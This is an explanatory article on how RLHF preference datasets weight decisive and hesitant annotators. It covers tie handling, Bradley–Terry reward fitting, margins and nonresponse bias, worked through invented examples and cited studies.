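# How decisive and hesitant annotators are weighted in AI preference data

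## How people's choices train an AI model, and the worry about hesitant annotators

Companies train AI models partly on people's choices. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the developer uses many thousands of these choices to steer the model towards the kind of answers people prefer. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call the people who judge the answers annotators or labelers. Some annotators pick a side on almost every comparison, while others often hesitate and either call the two answers equal or skip the question. The usual ways of collecting and using these choices may give decisive annotators more influence than hesitant ones over how the finished model behaves.

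### One comparison, two annotators

In an invented example, a user writes to a chatbot: "My father is 81 and has started getting lost on roads he knows. Should I take his car keys?" The model produces two responses. Response A tells the user to take the keys this week because other people's lives are at risk. Response B suggests a driving assessment and a talk with the father first, because he could lose his independence without the car.

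Two annotators, Petra and Owen, read the pair. Petra picks A within ten seconds. Owen reads both responses twice. He thinks A is right about the danger and B is right about the father, but he can't say which should count for more, so he marks the two as equal.

Petra's answer becomes a line of training data containing the request, the winning response and the losing response. What happens to Owen's answer depends on who runs the project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The labeling interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the team dropped the ties before training, so Owen's few minutes of thought would not have affected the model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used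 an older rule that would have counted his "equal" as half a vote for each response, but would have discarded the comparison if he had said he couldn't compare them.

### From a prompt to a trained model

The InstructGPT paper is old for this field, but it describes the whole procedure in unusual detail, and the order of the steps is still standard.

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt, the request that the model has to answer. About four fifths of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison training data came from OpenAI's customers, and the labelers wrote the rest. The model then writes several responses to each prompt. In the simplest set-up, an annotator sees two responses. OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine at a time because this is faster, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

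The annotator's verdict on a pair is the label. OpenAI used a screening test to pick the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, checking, among other things, how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. Even so, these labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The form of the question varies a good deal between projects. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, where the annotator has to choose a side. Lambert adds that developers have often reduced such graded answers to a winner and a loser before training.

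Together, the labels form a preference dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook-style treatment, represents each record as a triple of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. The triple doesn't include who the annotator was, how long the choice took or whether the annotator had any doubt about it. The same text warns that these records are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

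The developer then uses the dataset to train a reward model, a separate neural network that learns to score any response. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the developer trains the AI model itself by trial and error. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the AI model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step, so the annotators' comparisons affected it only through the reward model's scores.

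That contribution can be large. OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger, because the smaller model had been trained on the team's example answers and rankings. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that this procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

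### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from winners and losers to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the reward model scores the "take the keys" response at 2.1 and the "talk first" response at 1.0. The gap is 1.1, so the predicted probability of choosing "take the keys" is 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or about 0.75. Training works in reverse, estimating the gap from the choices. If three quarters of the recorded choices on a pair went to one response, the best-fitting gap for that pair would be about 1.1. Adding five points to both scores wouldn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

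The computer adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as it can. Each record adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the response the annotator chose. The formula gave A, Petra's choice, a probability of 0.75, so her record adds a penalty of about 0.29. If she had chosen B, it would have added about 1.39, and training would have pulled the two scores towards each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on differences in reward. It defends the formula because it yields a simple training objective, without claiming that it captures every way in which preferences vary.

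The formula has no place for Owen's "I can't choose", because the probabilities of A and B add up to one. A developer can still include a tie by coding it as 0.5, halfway between the codes for the two sides, as *RENEW* (2026) does in its version of the formula. The formula also doesn't account for who made each choice. The penalty is a sum over records, so an annotator with 900 records in the dataset affects the scores 900 times and one with 500 records affects them 500 times, unless somebody weights them differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a single score that depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons, modeled the labels and chose the training objective, rather than a neutral "human preference".

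*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular shortcut that uses the same triples and formula to train the AI model directly, making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the model's starting point. This method needs no separate reward model, but it learns from the same labels, so ties left out of the dataset are missing here too.

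### What human labels are for in 2026

Developers now train models on other signals as well as human choices. In mathematics or programming, they can often check an answer automatically, so they have less need to ask people which answer they prefer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's text, describes preferences as a tool for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. If so, the questions left for human choice include many that a careful person could easily struggle to decide.

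According to Lambert, a serious round of human preference collection costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Partly for this reason, many teams use AI-generated labels instead. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance of human and AI labels used to train their latest models.

The companies' own documents show that human labels are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, describes later-stage training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how its models should behave. It also says that Anthropic uses crowd workers from outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but not how many there are or how much weight their choices carry. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family,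 lists human-preference data among the material for later-stage training, along with data generated by other models. Google also sells preference tuning to business customers. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how they can adjust a Gemini model with their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, for tastes that are hard to define in any other way.

People's choices are used to measure models as well as to train them. The public site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two models' answers side by side and asks which is better, with a button for a tie.

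### The worry, set out as an argument

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, point out that the standard pipeline relies on the assumptions that each person has a preference between the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the truth where people disagree. They concentrate on the first two. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that many of these non-attitudes are recorded in the training data as preferences. They propose repeating questions and either dropping unstable answers or giving them less weight.

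The worry about hesitant annotators is about the opposite error, in which someone with real values has little influence on the data because they were honest about finding the choice hard. The two concerns can call for conflicting remedies, as in a small example from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Its participants used a five-point scale, and the researchers had 75 comparisons judged a second time. The same response won again 73.9% of the time when a participant had first called it "much better", compared with 58.6% when they had called it only "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested models on the "much better" judgments alone. This is a sensible way to get a clean signal, but it gives participants who seldom feel strongly little influence on the test.

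The worry becomes easier to examine as a chain of premises:

1. Hesitation lowers a person's weight in the data.
2. Readiness to decide belongs partly to the person and not only to the question.
3. People who hesitate hold different values from people who decide.
4. The difference survives into the trained model.
5. Decisive people have no claim to the extra weight.

If all five premises hold, the trained model reflects the values of decisive people more than it should. No published study appears to follow the whole process from an annotator's hesitation to a finished model's values, so each premise needs its own evidence.

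Premise 1 follows mostly from counting records. Suppose Petra and Owen each judge 100 comparisons, and she picks a side on 95 while he picks one on 60. If the project drops ties, it keeps 95 records from her and 60 from him for the same amount of work.

That loss falls on particular people only if premise 2 holds and some people hesitate more than others across many kinds of question. Perhaps the car keys question would make most people hesitate, and Petra happened to find it easy. Then she will get stuck on some other hard question that Owen finds easy, and over several hundred comparisons the two will end up with about the same weight.

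The worry also depends on premise 3, that hesitant annotators want something different from decisive ones. If Owen, when pressed for an answer, would lean towards A as often as Petra picks it, leaving out his ties makes the dataset smaller without skewing it. The skew depends on the gap in weight multiplied by the gap in values, so it grows with either gap and disappears if either is zero. For example, suppose half of all annotators are like Petra and half are like Owen, but the Petras supply 60% of the records. If the Petras prefer the blunter response on 70% of pairs and the Owens would prefer it on 50%, the pooled share for the blunter response is 62%, compared with 60% under equal weights.

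Premise 4 concerns whether such a tilt persists through the rest of training. The reward model generalizes from the records to responses no annotator saw, the last training step pushes the AI model towards whatever scores highest, and written principles and AI-made labels also influence the same behavior. A two-point tilt in the records could therefore disappear or grow.

Premise 5 is a claim about what ought to happen, so measurement alone won't settle it. Petra may have answered in ten seconds because she spent years as a driving examiner and has seen the consequences of waiting, in which case many people would want her answer to count for more than Owen's. But she may also have answered quickly because she dislikes leaving a question open.

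## What it can mean when an annotator does not pick a side

An annotator may mark two answers as equal because they are torn between them and the form has no option for saying so. Others do it because they see no difference in quality, dislike both answers, or want to finish quickly. How useful a tie is as data depends on the reason for it.

### Reasons for a tie

Suppose a user pastes a short story into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. One response says bluntly and accurately that it isn't, because the ending depends on a coincidence and the characters keep telling each other things they already know. The other is kind and vague, praising the warmth of the writing and suggesting "a little more polish".

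An annotator might find the two responses equally good, which economists call indifference. An indifferent annotator would be content to choose by coin flip. Indifference is more likely with two responses that differ by a few words than with this pair.

Owen hesitates because accuracy and tact conflict. The blunt response is more accurate and the kind one is more tactful, and he can't decide how much accuracy to give up for tact. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) lists conflict among several causes of hesitation that psychologists and philosophers have described. People also hesitate when neither option is good enough. For example, an annotator might think that the blunt response would crush a beginner and that the kind one would encourage a hopeless submission. People can also hesitate when both options are attractive, because choosing one means giving up the other.

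Annotators may choose a tie for reasons that have little to do with the responses. An annotator who never reads fiction may have no opinion. Another may prefer the blunt response but mark a tie because they suspect that the project's managers want warmth. This suspicion can be reasonable, since OpenAI picked its InstructGPT labelers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Someone else may feel that it isn't their place to decide whether strangers should hear the truth about their writing. Psychologists call the habit of handing decisions to others buck-passing. A tie also saves effort, because an annotator can press the button without spending several minutes reading the story and both responses properly.

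*A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* (Berens and Funke, 2020) found that refusing both options and postponing a decision can have different causes. Its 312 participants each read eight situations from student life and could choose an option, postpone the decision or refuse both options. Refusals depended only on the situation, mainly on how unattractive the options were. Postponing depended on time pressure and on how hard the choice felt, but also on how indecisive the person was in general. If annotators behave similarly, a tie that means "both are bad" mostly reflects the responses, while one that means "I can't decide yet" partly reflects the annotator's general indecisiveness. However, the situations were hypothetical, and annotators usually can't return to a comparison later.

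### The small-improvement test

A simple test can rule out exact equality. Improve one of the responses a little and ask again. If the two really were equal, the improved one should now win. The philosopher Ruth Chang sets out the reasoning in *Hard Choices* (2017), in steps that come to this:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
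4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The last step holds because swapping one thing for an equally good one doesn't change any comparison. If A and B were equal, A+ would have to be better than B as well as A. Chang's example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. Whipped cream improves the pie, yet a person may still find that neither dessert tastes better than the other. The improvement has to be noticeable, so Chang allows a second dollop and some cinnamon if the first makes too little difference.

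Someone could revise the blunt response to the short story by adding a sentence that points out the story's best paragraph. If Owen agrees that the new version is better than the old one but still can't choose between it and the kind response, his original tie didn't mean that he found the two responses equally good.

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, ran what they describe as the first experiments on whether people answer in this way. They illustrate the hard-case pattern with a choice between careers as a lawyer and as an artist. Two extra days of holiday make the legal career better than it was, but still not better than the artistic one. Between two equally appealing law firms, the same two days would decide the choice. A significant majority of participants showed the hard-case pattern when the options were of very different kinds.

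One objection is that one of the responses may be better and Owen can't tell which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies that a person's own judgment settles some questions, such as whether this cup of coffee tastes better to you than that cup of tea. This reply works for a project that asks annotators which response they personally like, but less well for one that asks which response would help the user more, since Owen could be wrong about that. For questions of the second kind, Chang also argues from the example of a committee that studies two job candidates exhaustively and still concludes that neither has shown more talent. An annotator with a few minutes per comparison can't study the responses that thoroughly, so the example doesn't fit Owen's case as well.

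Owen may also simply be unable to notice small differences. Suppose he values the blunt response at 0, the kind one at 1 and the improved blunt one at 2, but notices only gaps larger than 1.5. He will prefer the improved blunt response to the original, but won't be able to rank either against the kind one. The test's conclusion that the options aren't equal still holds, but they have an ordinary ranking that he can't fully detect.

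### Incomparable, or on a par

Chang thinks two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par", whereas many philosophers conclude that they can't be compared at all. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor named Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. No single small step back up the series seems able to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart and Michelangelo must then be comparable too, although "better", "worse" and "equal" all fail to describe them.

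The argument closely resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else. Chang admits this but argues that these cases don't depend on vague words in the same way. Other philosophers think they do, and that in a hard case it's indeterminate which option is better.

Messerli and Reuter looked for evidence by varying the size of the improvement. If two careers are strictly incomparable, anyone who finally chooses law does so for the extra holidays. People who care a lot about holidays should therefore switch for fewer of them. If the careers are roughly comparable, there's no reason to expect this. The experiments counted against strict incomparability in at least some hard cases.

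The difference affects what a developer can learn from a tie. If Owen thinks the two responses are on a par, he considers them broadly similar in quality, and a much worse response would rank below both. If he thinks they're incomparable, the developer can't infer even that. Oxford Law Faculty's *The Parity Model*, which presents Chang's work on AI, describes most current systems as built on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to the other.

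### Telling indecision from indifference by watching choices

Economists have traditionally inferred preferences from people's choices, but a person who has to choose will pick something whether indifferent or torn. Eliaz and Ok (2006) argued in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that an observer may still be able to tell the two apart by looking at how the person treats other options. The person counts as indifferent between two options only if any third option that beats one also beats the other, and any that loses to one also loses to the other.

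In their example, Mrs. Watson must buy one item for her two children to share. One child ranks the items y, z, x and the other ranks them x, y, z. Both prefer y to z, so she never buys z when y is available. The children disagree about whether x is better than y and whether x is better than z, so she has no clear choice in either case. Indifference can't explain this. If x were as good as y and also as good as z, then y and z would be equally good, but she always chooses y over z, so she must be indecisive about x.

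*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) applies the same idea to repeated choices. Suppose an annotator always prefers the improved blunt response to the original one, but picks the kind response about half the time against either. By the paper's definition, this annotator is indecisive about the kind response. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that the method is crude because it considers only whether a person ever chooses an option. Someone who picks one response 99 times in 100 would count as undecided, even though the hundredth choice was probably a slip.

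The blog post *A Madness to Her Method* (2010) objects that Mrs. Watson's rule is irrational. If she settles unclear choices with a coin, a patient trader could get her to swap y for x and then x for z, leaving her with something both children like less than what she started with. She runs this risk if she flips coins and forgets what she originally had, but not if she keeps what she has whenever she can't decide.

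In experiments, people often hesitate without being inconsistent. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) examined people who could postpone choosing, including some whose departures from standard rational choice showed up in their postponements. Most of these people were better described by a rule under which a person chooses an option if it beats all the others and otherwise waits. Every choice made under that rule is consistent. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) tries to separate indifference from an inability to rank the options by letting participants select several options at once and letting some of them pay a small expected cost to avoid or delay the choice. A person who is happy with either option can select both and has no reason to pay.

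### Five models of hesitation

McElfresh and colleagues turned several of these explanations into formulas and checked which ones fitted real answers. In every model a person gives each option i a utility u(i), a number for how much they value it, and has a personal threshold λ (lambda) that governs hesitation. The person scores three possible answers: picking i, picking j, and hesitating. Random noise then disturbs the scores, and the highest one wins. With S₁, S₂ and S₀ as the scores for the three answers, the probability of hesitating is

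P(hesitate) = exp(S₀) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

The models differ in how they set the scores. To get the score for picking j, swap i and j.

| Model | The person hesitates when | Score for picking i | Score for hesitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the options are close in value | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
| Max-δ | the options are far apart in value | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × abs(u(i) − u(j)) − λ |
| Min-U | both options are worth less than λ | u(i) | λ |
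| Max-U | both options are worth more than λ | u(i) − u(j) | max(u(i), u(j)) − λ |
| Dom | neither option wins by at least λ on every feature | the smallest lead of i over j on any feature | λ |

The Max-U formulas come from the paper's appendix, because those in its main text don't produce the rule that the paper describes in words.

An invented example shows how the models differ. The blunt response scores 5 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, a total of 6. The kind response scores 1 for accuracy and 4 for kindness, a total of 5. If λ is 2 and noise is ignored, a Min-δ annotator hesitates because the totals are only 1 apart, a Max-U annotator because both totals are above 2, and a Dom annotator because each response loses on one feature. Max-δ and Min-U annotators pick the blunt response. If a warmer rewrite raises the blunt response's kindness score to 7, the Min-δ and Dom annotators pick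 it without hesitating. The Max-U annotator still hesitates because both totals are still above 2.

To test the models, the team asked people on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption. Everyone judged 40 pairs. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, 132 remained in a group that could answer "flip a coin" and 132 in a group that had to choose a patient.

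Of the 132 people offered the coin, 26 never used it. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted every model to half of the person's answers and tested it on the other half. Min-δ, which matches the common assumption that people hesitate between options they value almost equally, was the best model for 27% of them. Max-U was best for 21%, Max-δ for 10%, Min-U for 8% and Dom for none. A small neural network was best for 28%, but it mostly memorized the answers it was trained on. In the median case, it assigned a probability of about 96% to each of those answers and about 32% to each new one, slightly worse than random guessing.

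People seem to hesitate for different reasons even when they face the same kind of question. The exact shares are less certain, because the models had only 20 training answers per person and the margins were thin. Min-δ typically gave a new answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for a standard choice model with no special theory of hesitation. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the ranking used the training answers, as in its text, or the test answers, as in the caption of its results table. Max-U did well among people who could flip a coin but was the best model for only 1% of those who couldn't. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may reason differently when they have to choose, or that the paper's modeling assumptions are wrong.

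The failure of Dom doesn't show that conflict is rare, because requiring a win on every feature is only one way to describe conflict. Unlike a tie between chatbot responses, a coin flip between patients gives both an equal chance of the kidney, so some participants may have chosen it out of fairness.

### Having no opinion

All five models assume that the person values the options. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), doubted that this was true of many people who answered political surveys. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues the answers changed so much that people seemed to be responding almost at random, as the profile *Philip Converse* recounts. Converse called these answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

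His argument used a deliberately stark model in which people either have a fixed opinion or answer at random. If the model is right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, and their second answer should not help predict their third. The results matched this prediction almost perfectly for a question about the government's role in electric power and housing. On other questions, a few people seemed to have really changed their minds.

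*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* later reanalyzed the same interviews and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because a person's answers can vary over time without the person lacking an attitude. The same seems true of annotators. Owen might pick the blunt response on Monday and the kind one on Thursday because he cares about both accuracy and tact. A project that discards unstable answers, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, would lose some answers from people like him along with the guesses.

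Since annotators without an opinion may also pick a side, a high decision rate is no proof of having opinions.

### One label for every kind of hesitation

Most preference datasets that keep ties don't record the reason for them, so the developer has to treat them all the same way. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side suits indifference, because it pulls the two scores together. It adds half the penalty for each side, and that total is smallest when the scores are equal. In a pilot with kidney patients, McElfresh and colleagues found that hesitation doesn't behave like half a vote for each side.

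When an annotator thinks both responses are terrible, the half-vote has the same effect as when both are excellent. Training uses only the gap between the two scores, so the half-vote does not train the reward model to score both responses low.

Ties from annotators who find responses on a par cause a different problem. Suppose Owen ties the blunt response with the kind one, ties an improved blunt response with the kind one, and prefers the improved blunt response to the original. No set of scores can make the responses in each tie equal and also put the improved response above the original. If each comparison is recorded once and a tie counts as half a vote for each response, the best fit places the improved response about 0.76 above the kind one and the original about 0.76 below it. The formula then predicts that the kind response beats the original blunt one 68% of the time and loses to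 the improved one 68% of the time, although Owen expressed neither preference.

Dropping ties makes sense if the annotator had no opinion or was saving effort. If the annotator was hiding a preference, it throws away a real vote. If the annotator was torn between the different merits of the two responses, the remaining records for that pair come from people who found one merit clearly more important, and the dataset no longer shows that anyone thought the question was close.

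The interface that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 had separate options for "equal" and "can't compare". With a single tie button, two annotators can each tie on 40 out of 100 comparisons, one because she saw merit on both sides and the other because he had stopped reading, and both will have a decision rate of 60%. If the developer gives extra weight to their remaining answers to make up for the ties, the careful annotator regains some of the influence she lost by being careful, but the other annotator's careless answers also count for more.

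## How preference datasets give decisive annotators more weight

How much influence an annotator loses by marking a tie depends on how the developer handles ties. Even when every annotator picks a side, hesitant annotators can lose influence to decisive ones.

An annotator's weight is how far their answers move the gap between two responses' fitted scores. Suppose many people judge the same pair and the reward model can fit that pair freely. The best-fitting gap then depends only on how the recorded choices divide:

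gap = ln(share for A / share for B)

Each record for A pushes the gap up and each record for B pushes it down, so the push from annotator i is

push_i = n_i × d_i × m_i × (2p_i − 1)

Here n_i is the number of comparisons person i judges, d_i is their decision rate, m_i is how many times training counts each of their records, and p_i is the probability that they choose A when they choose at all. The last factor is +1 for someone who always picks A, −1 for someone who always picks B, and zero for someone who picks each equally often. If the pushes sum to more than zero, A gets the higher score.

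Any of the four factors can give a decisive annotator more weight. A real reward model scores every pair with one network, so training on one pair also affects others, but a single pair is enough to show where the extra weight comes from.

### Dropped ties

Suppose 100 people judge the pair about the father's car keys. Forty of them resemble Petra, with a 95% chance of picking a side and a 70% chance of leaning towards "take the keys". The other sixty resemble Owen, with a 50% chance of picking a side and a 35% chance of leaning towards "take the keys". On average, the votes come out like this:

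| | People | Sides picked | Votes for "take the keys" | Votes for it if everyone had picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 40 | 38 | 26.6 | 28 |
| Hesitant | 60 | 30 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Everyone | 100 | 68 | 37.1 (54.6%) | 49 (49%) |

"Take the keys" would have narrowly lost if everyone had answered. Once the developer drops the ties, it wins with 54.6%, and the fitted gap moves from −0.04 to +0.18. The decisive people make up 40% of the group but supply 56% of the records, so each of them has 1.9 times the weight of a hesitant person.

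In general,

recorded share for A = Σd_i p_i / Σd_i = mean(p) + Cov(d, p) / mean(d)

The covariance, Cov(d, p), measures how far decision rates and leans rise and fall together. The second form follows from the first because the average of d_i p_i equals mean(d) × mean(p) plus the covariance. Dividing by mean(d) leaves the true share, mean(p), plus an error of Cov(d, p) / mean(d). In the example, the error is 0.0378 / 0.68, or 5.6 percentage points. The calculation assumes that each annotator leans the same way on comparisons they mark as ties as on those they decide. Checking this would require having annotators choose a side on the comparisons they tied.

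Survey statisticians have long used this formula for nonresponse, where some people in a sample never fill in the questionnaire. In *Working with Response Probabilities*, Bethlehem writes the bias as the correlation between people's willingness to respond and their answers, multiplied by the spread of each and divided by the average response rate. The bias is zero if willingness is unrelated to the answers or the same for everyone, and otherwise it tends to grow as the response rate falls. Bethlehem also derives the maximum possible bias. With an average decision rate of 68% and leans as spread out as in the car keys example, dropping ties could shift the result by at most 11.8 points.

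Developers have dropped hesitant answers in several ways. OpenAI threw out the ties in the InstructGPT data. Christiano and colleagues left out only the pairs that a contractor couldn't compare. Their contractors compared one- to two-second clips from games and robot simulations, usually within three to five seconds, so conflicts of values like Owen's probably rarely came up.

Other projects collected no ties but discarded weak preferences. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic did this for an early assistant. Crowd workers indicated how strongly they preferred a response, and Anthropic kept only comparisons rated above the weakest setting. Meta was stricter with its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators rated their chosen response "significantly better", "better", "slightly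 better" or "marginally better", and Meta trained only on comparisons with the top two ratings.

Under a rule like Meta's, a person's effective decision rate is how often they give a strong enough label. If the decisive people in the car keys example did so on 80% of comparisons and the hesitant people on 20%, the recorded share for "take the keys" would be 60.5%. A hesitant annotator who accurately reports a slight preference would have no more influence than one who skips the question.

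### Half-votes and the datasets of 2025 and 2026

Counting a tie as half a vote for each response keeps every annotator's answer, but it always produces the same winner as dropping the ties, because it adds the same number of votes to both sides. It only narrows the winner's lead over an even split, multiplying it by the average decision rate. In the car keys example, the 32 ties add 16 votes to each side, and "take the keys" ends up with 53.1%. This is closer to the true 49% but still a majority. The lead shrinks from 4.6 points to 3.1, which is 68% of its former size.

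Half-votes can also introduce an error where dropping ties would cause none. Suppose all 100 people decide half the time and lean towards A 70% of the time. Dropping the ties gives the correct 70%, because everyone loses the same proportion of votes. Half-votes give 60%, because they count each tie as an even split even though people still lean towards A in 70% of the ties.

Researchers still handled ties in different ways in 2025 and 2026. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia released for anyone to use. Annotators couldn't mark a pair as a tie, so a pair counts as one only if their opposing judgments average out to roughly zero. Nvidia published these tied pairs but didn't train its reward models on them.

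*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response on several public datasets, including HelpSteer3. If one of four annotators picks A and the other three choose a tie, A's share is 62.5%, compared with 100% if the ties are dropped. The three hesitant annotators thus keep some influence, and one decisive annotator's choice isn't treated as unanimous. The researchers then discard every pair that comes out at exactly 50%, which removes pairs that all four annotators call a tie as well as pairs on which they split two against two.

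For some purposes, it may hardly matter whether ties are left out or coded as 0.5. *RENEW*, a 2026 paper on learning models of simple simulated worlds, leaves them out by default but also tests coding them as 0.5. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties reduced the average error of a standard method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Across three environments, the researchers found no consistent pattern, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. However, their judge was a program that declared a tie only when two candidates were exactly equally accurate, so the experiment couldn't detect the information lost when a hesitant person leans toward one candidate but records a tie.

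How often a tilt of five or six points would change results depends on how close the contests are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured the margins between pairs of AI models on Chatbot Arena, using only pairs with at least 200 votes for one side or the other. In the median contest the winner was 32 points above an even split, far too much for a tilt of that size to reverse. In the closest tenth the winner was at most about 8 points ahead, and the tilt could reverse some of those results.

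Lee also found that ties cluster in close contests, so dropping them removes the most votes where a lean among the remaining voters could most affect the result. Lee drops ties as a "best case" for how quickly an evaluation can detect a difference between two models, since votes for one side carry more information about direction than ties do. However, the result then reflects only the annotators who chose a side.

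### Strength of preference

Annotators who pick a side can still differ in how much their choice counts. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes an earlier Meta project in which annotators had to choose one of two responses and then rate how much better it was. The lowest of the four ratings was "negligibly better/ unsure", so it covered both people who saw almost no difference and people who saw a difference but couldn't weigh it.

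Meta used the ratings through a margin, a number m subtracted from the winner's lead before the computer works out the penalty:

penalty = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The team tried a small set of margins, from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for the lowest rating, and a large set, from 3 down to 0. With the large set, a "significantly better" record has the same penalty at a lead of 3 as an "unsure" record has at a lead of 0. The "significantly better" record therefore keeps widening the gap between the scores long after the "unsure" record has almost stopped doing so.

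In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced a simpler rule for an earlier Nvidia dataset. Their scaled loss multiplies the ordinary penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They point out that this is similar to showing the model the strongly rated pairs more often, so one "much better" rating counts like three "slightly better" ratings.

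Suppose Petra gives A the highest rating on the scale, Owen gives B the lowest, and nobody else judges the pair. The two rules settle their disagreement as follows:

| How training uses the ratings | Fitted gap | Predicted chance of A being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 50% |
| Small margins (1 against 0) | 0.5 | 62% |
| Scaled loss (3 against 1) | 1.1 | 75% |
| Large margins (3 against 0) | 1.5 | 82% |

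The Llama 3 rule would drop Owen's record and keep only Petra's. The table applies the scaled loss to individual ratings for comparison, whereas Nvidia applied it to averages of several annotators' ratings.

These rules bring modest gains on the tests that developers use. In Meta's experiment, the reward model agreed with 62.5% of held-out human choices without a margin, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. Nvidia's scaled loss raised its reward model's score on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known, from 91.5 to 92.7, while margins left it at 91.5. Neither test measures whether the extra weight went to the right people. Meta's test compares the model with choices from the same annotators, and RewardBench consists largely of pairs in which one response is plainly better, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem.

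Weak ratings are hard to predict, which is the argument for giving them little weight. Without margins, Meta's reward model matched 79.1% of the "significantly better" choices but only 54.5% of the lowest-rated ones, where guessing would get 50%. Touvron and colleagues add that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. But choices that are hard to predict individually can still favor one kind of response overall. If hesitant annotators choose the gentler response 55% of the time, a model that always predicts the gentler response will match only 55% of their choices, yet over 100,000 comparisons the gentler responses will get about 10,000 more votes than the alternatives.

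Margins haven't become standard. According to Lambert, Meta removed them for Llama 3 because the benefit faded as it scaled up. Lambert also describes the use of preference strength in general as unsettled. Whether a strong preference deserves extra weight is partly a moral question, which none of these experiments was designed to answer.

Weak ratings became more common as Meta's models improved. Touvron and colleagues collected their data in 14 weekly batches, and over that time the share of "negligibly better/unsure" ratings rose sharply while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. They attribute this to better models more often giving annotators two equally good answers, and don't suggest that the annotators had become more timid.

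This trend could worsen the tilt for a developer who drops weak answers. Suppose closer pairs lower everyone's decision rate in the car keys example by 25 percentage points, to 70% for the decisive group and 25% for the hesitant group. The covariance stays the same but the average decision rate falls from 68% to 43%, so the recorded share for "take the keys" rises from 54.6% to 57.8%. If both groups' rates fell by the same proportion instead, the tilt wouldn't change. Touvron and colleagues report the ratings by batch and not by annotator, so we can't tell from their data which case is closer to the truth.

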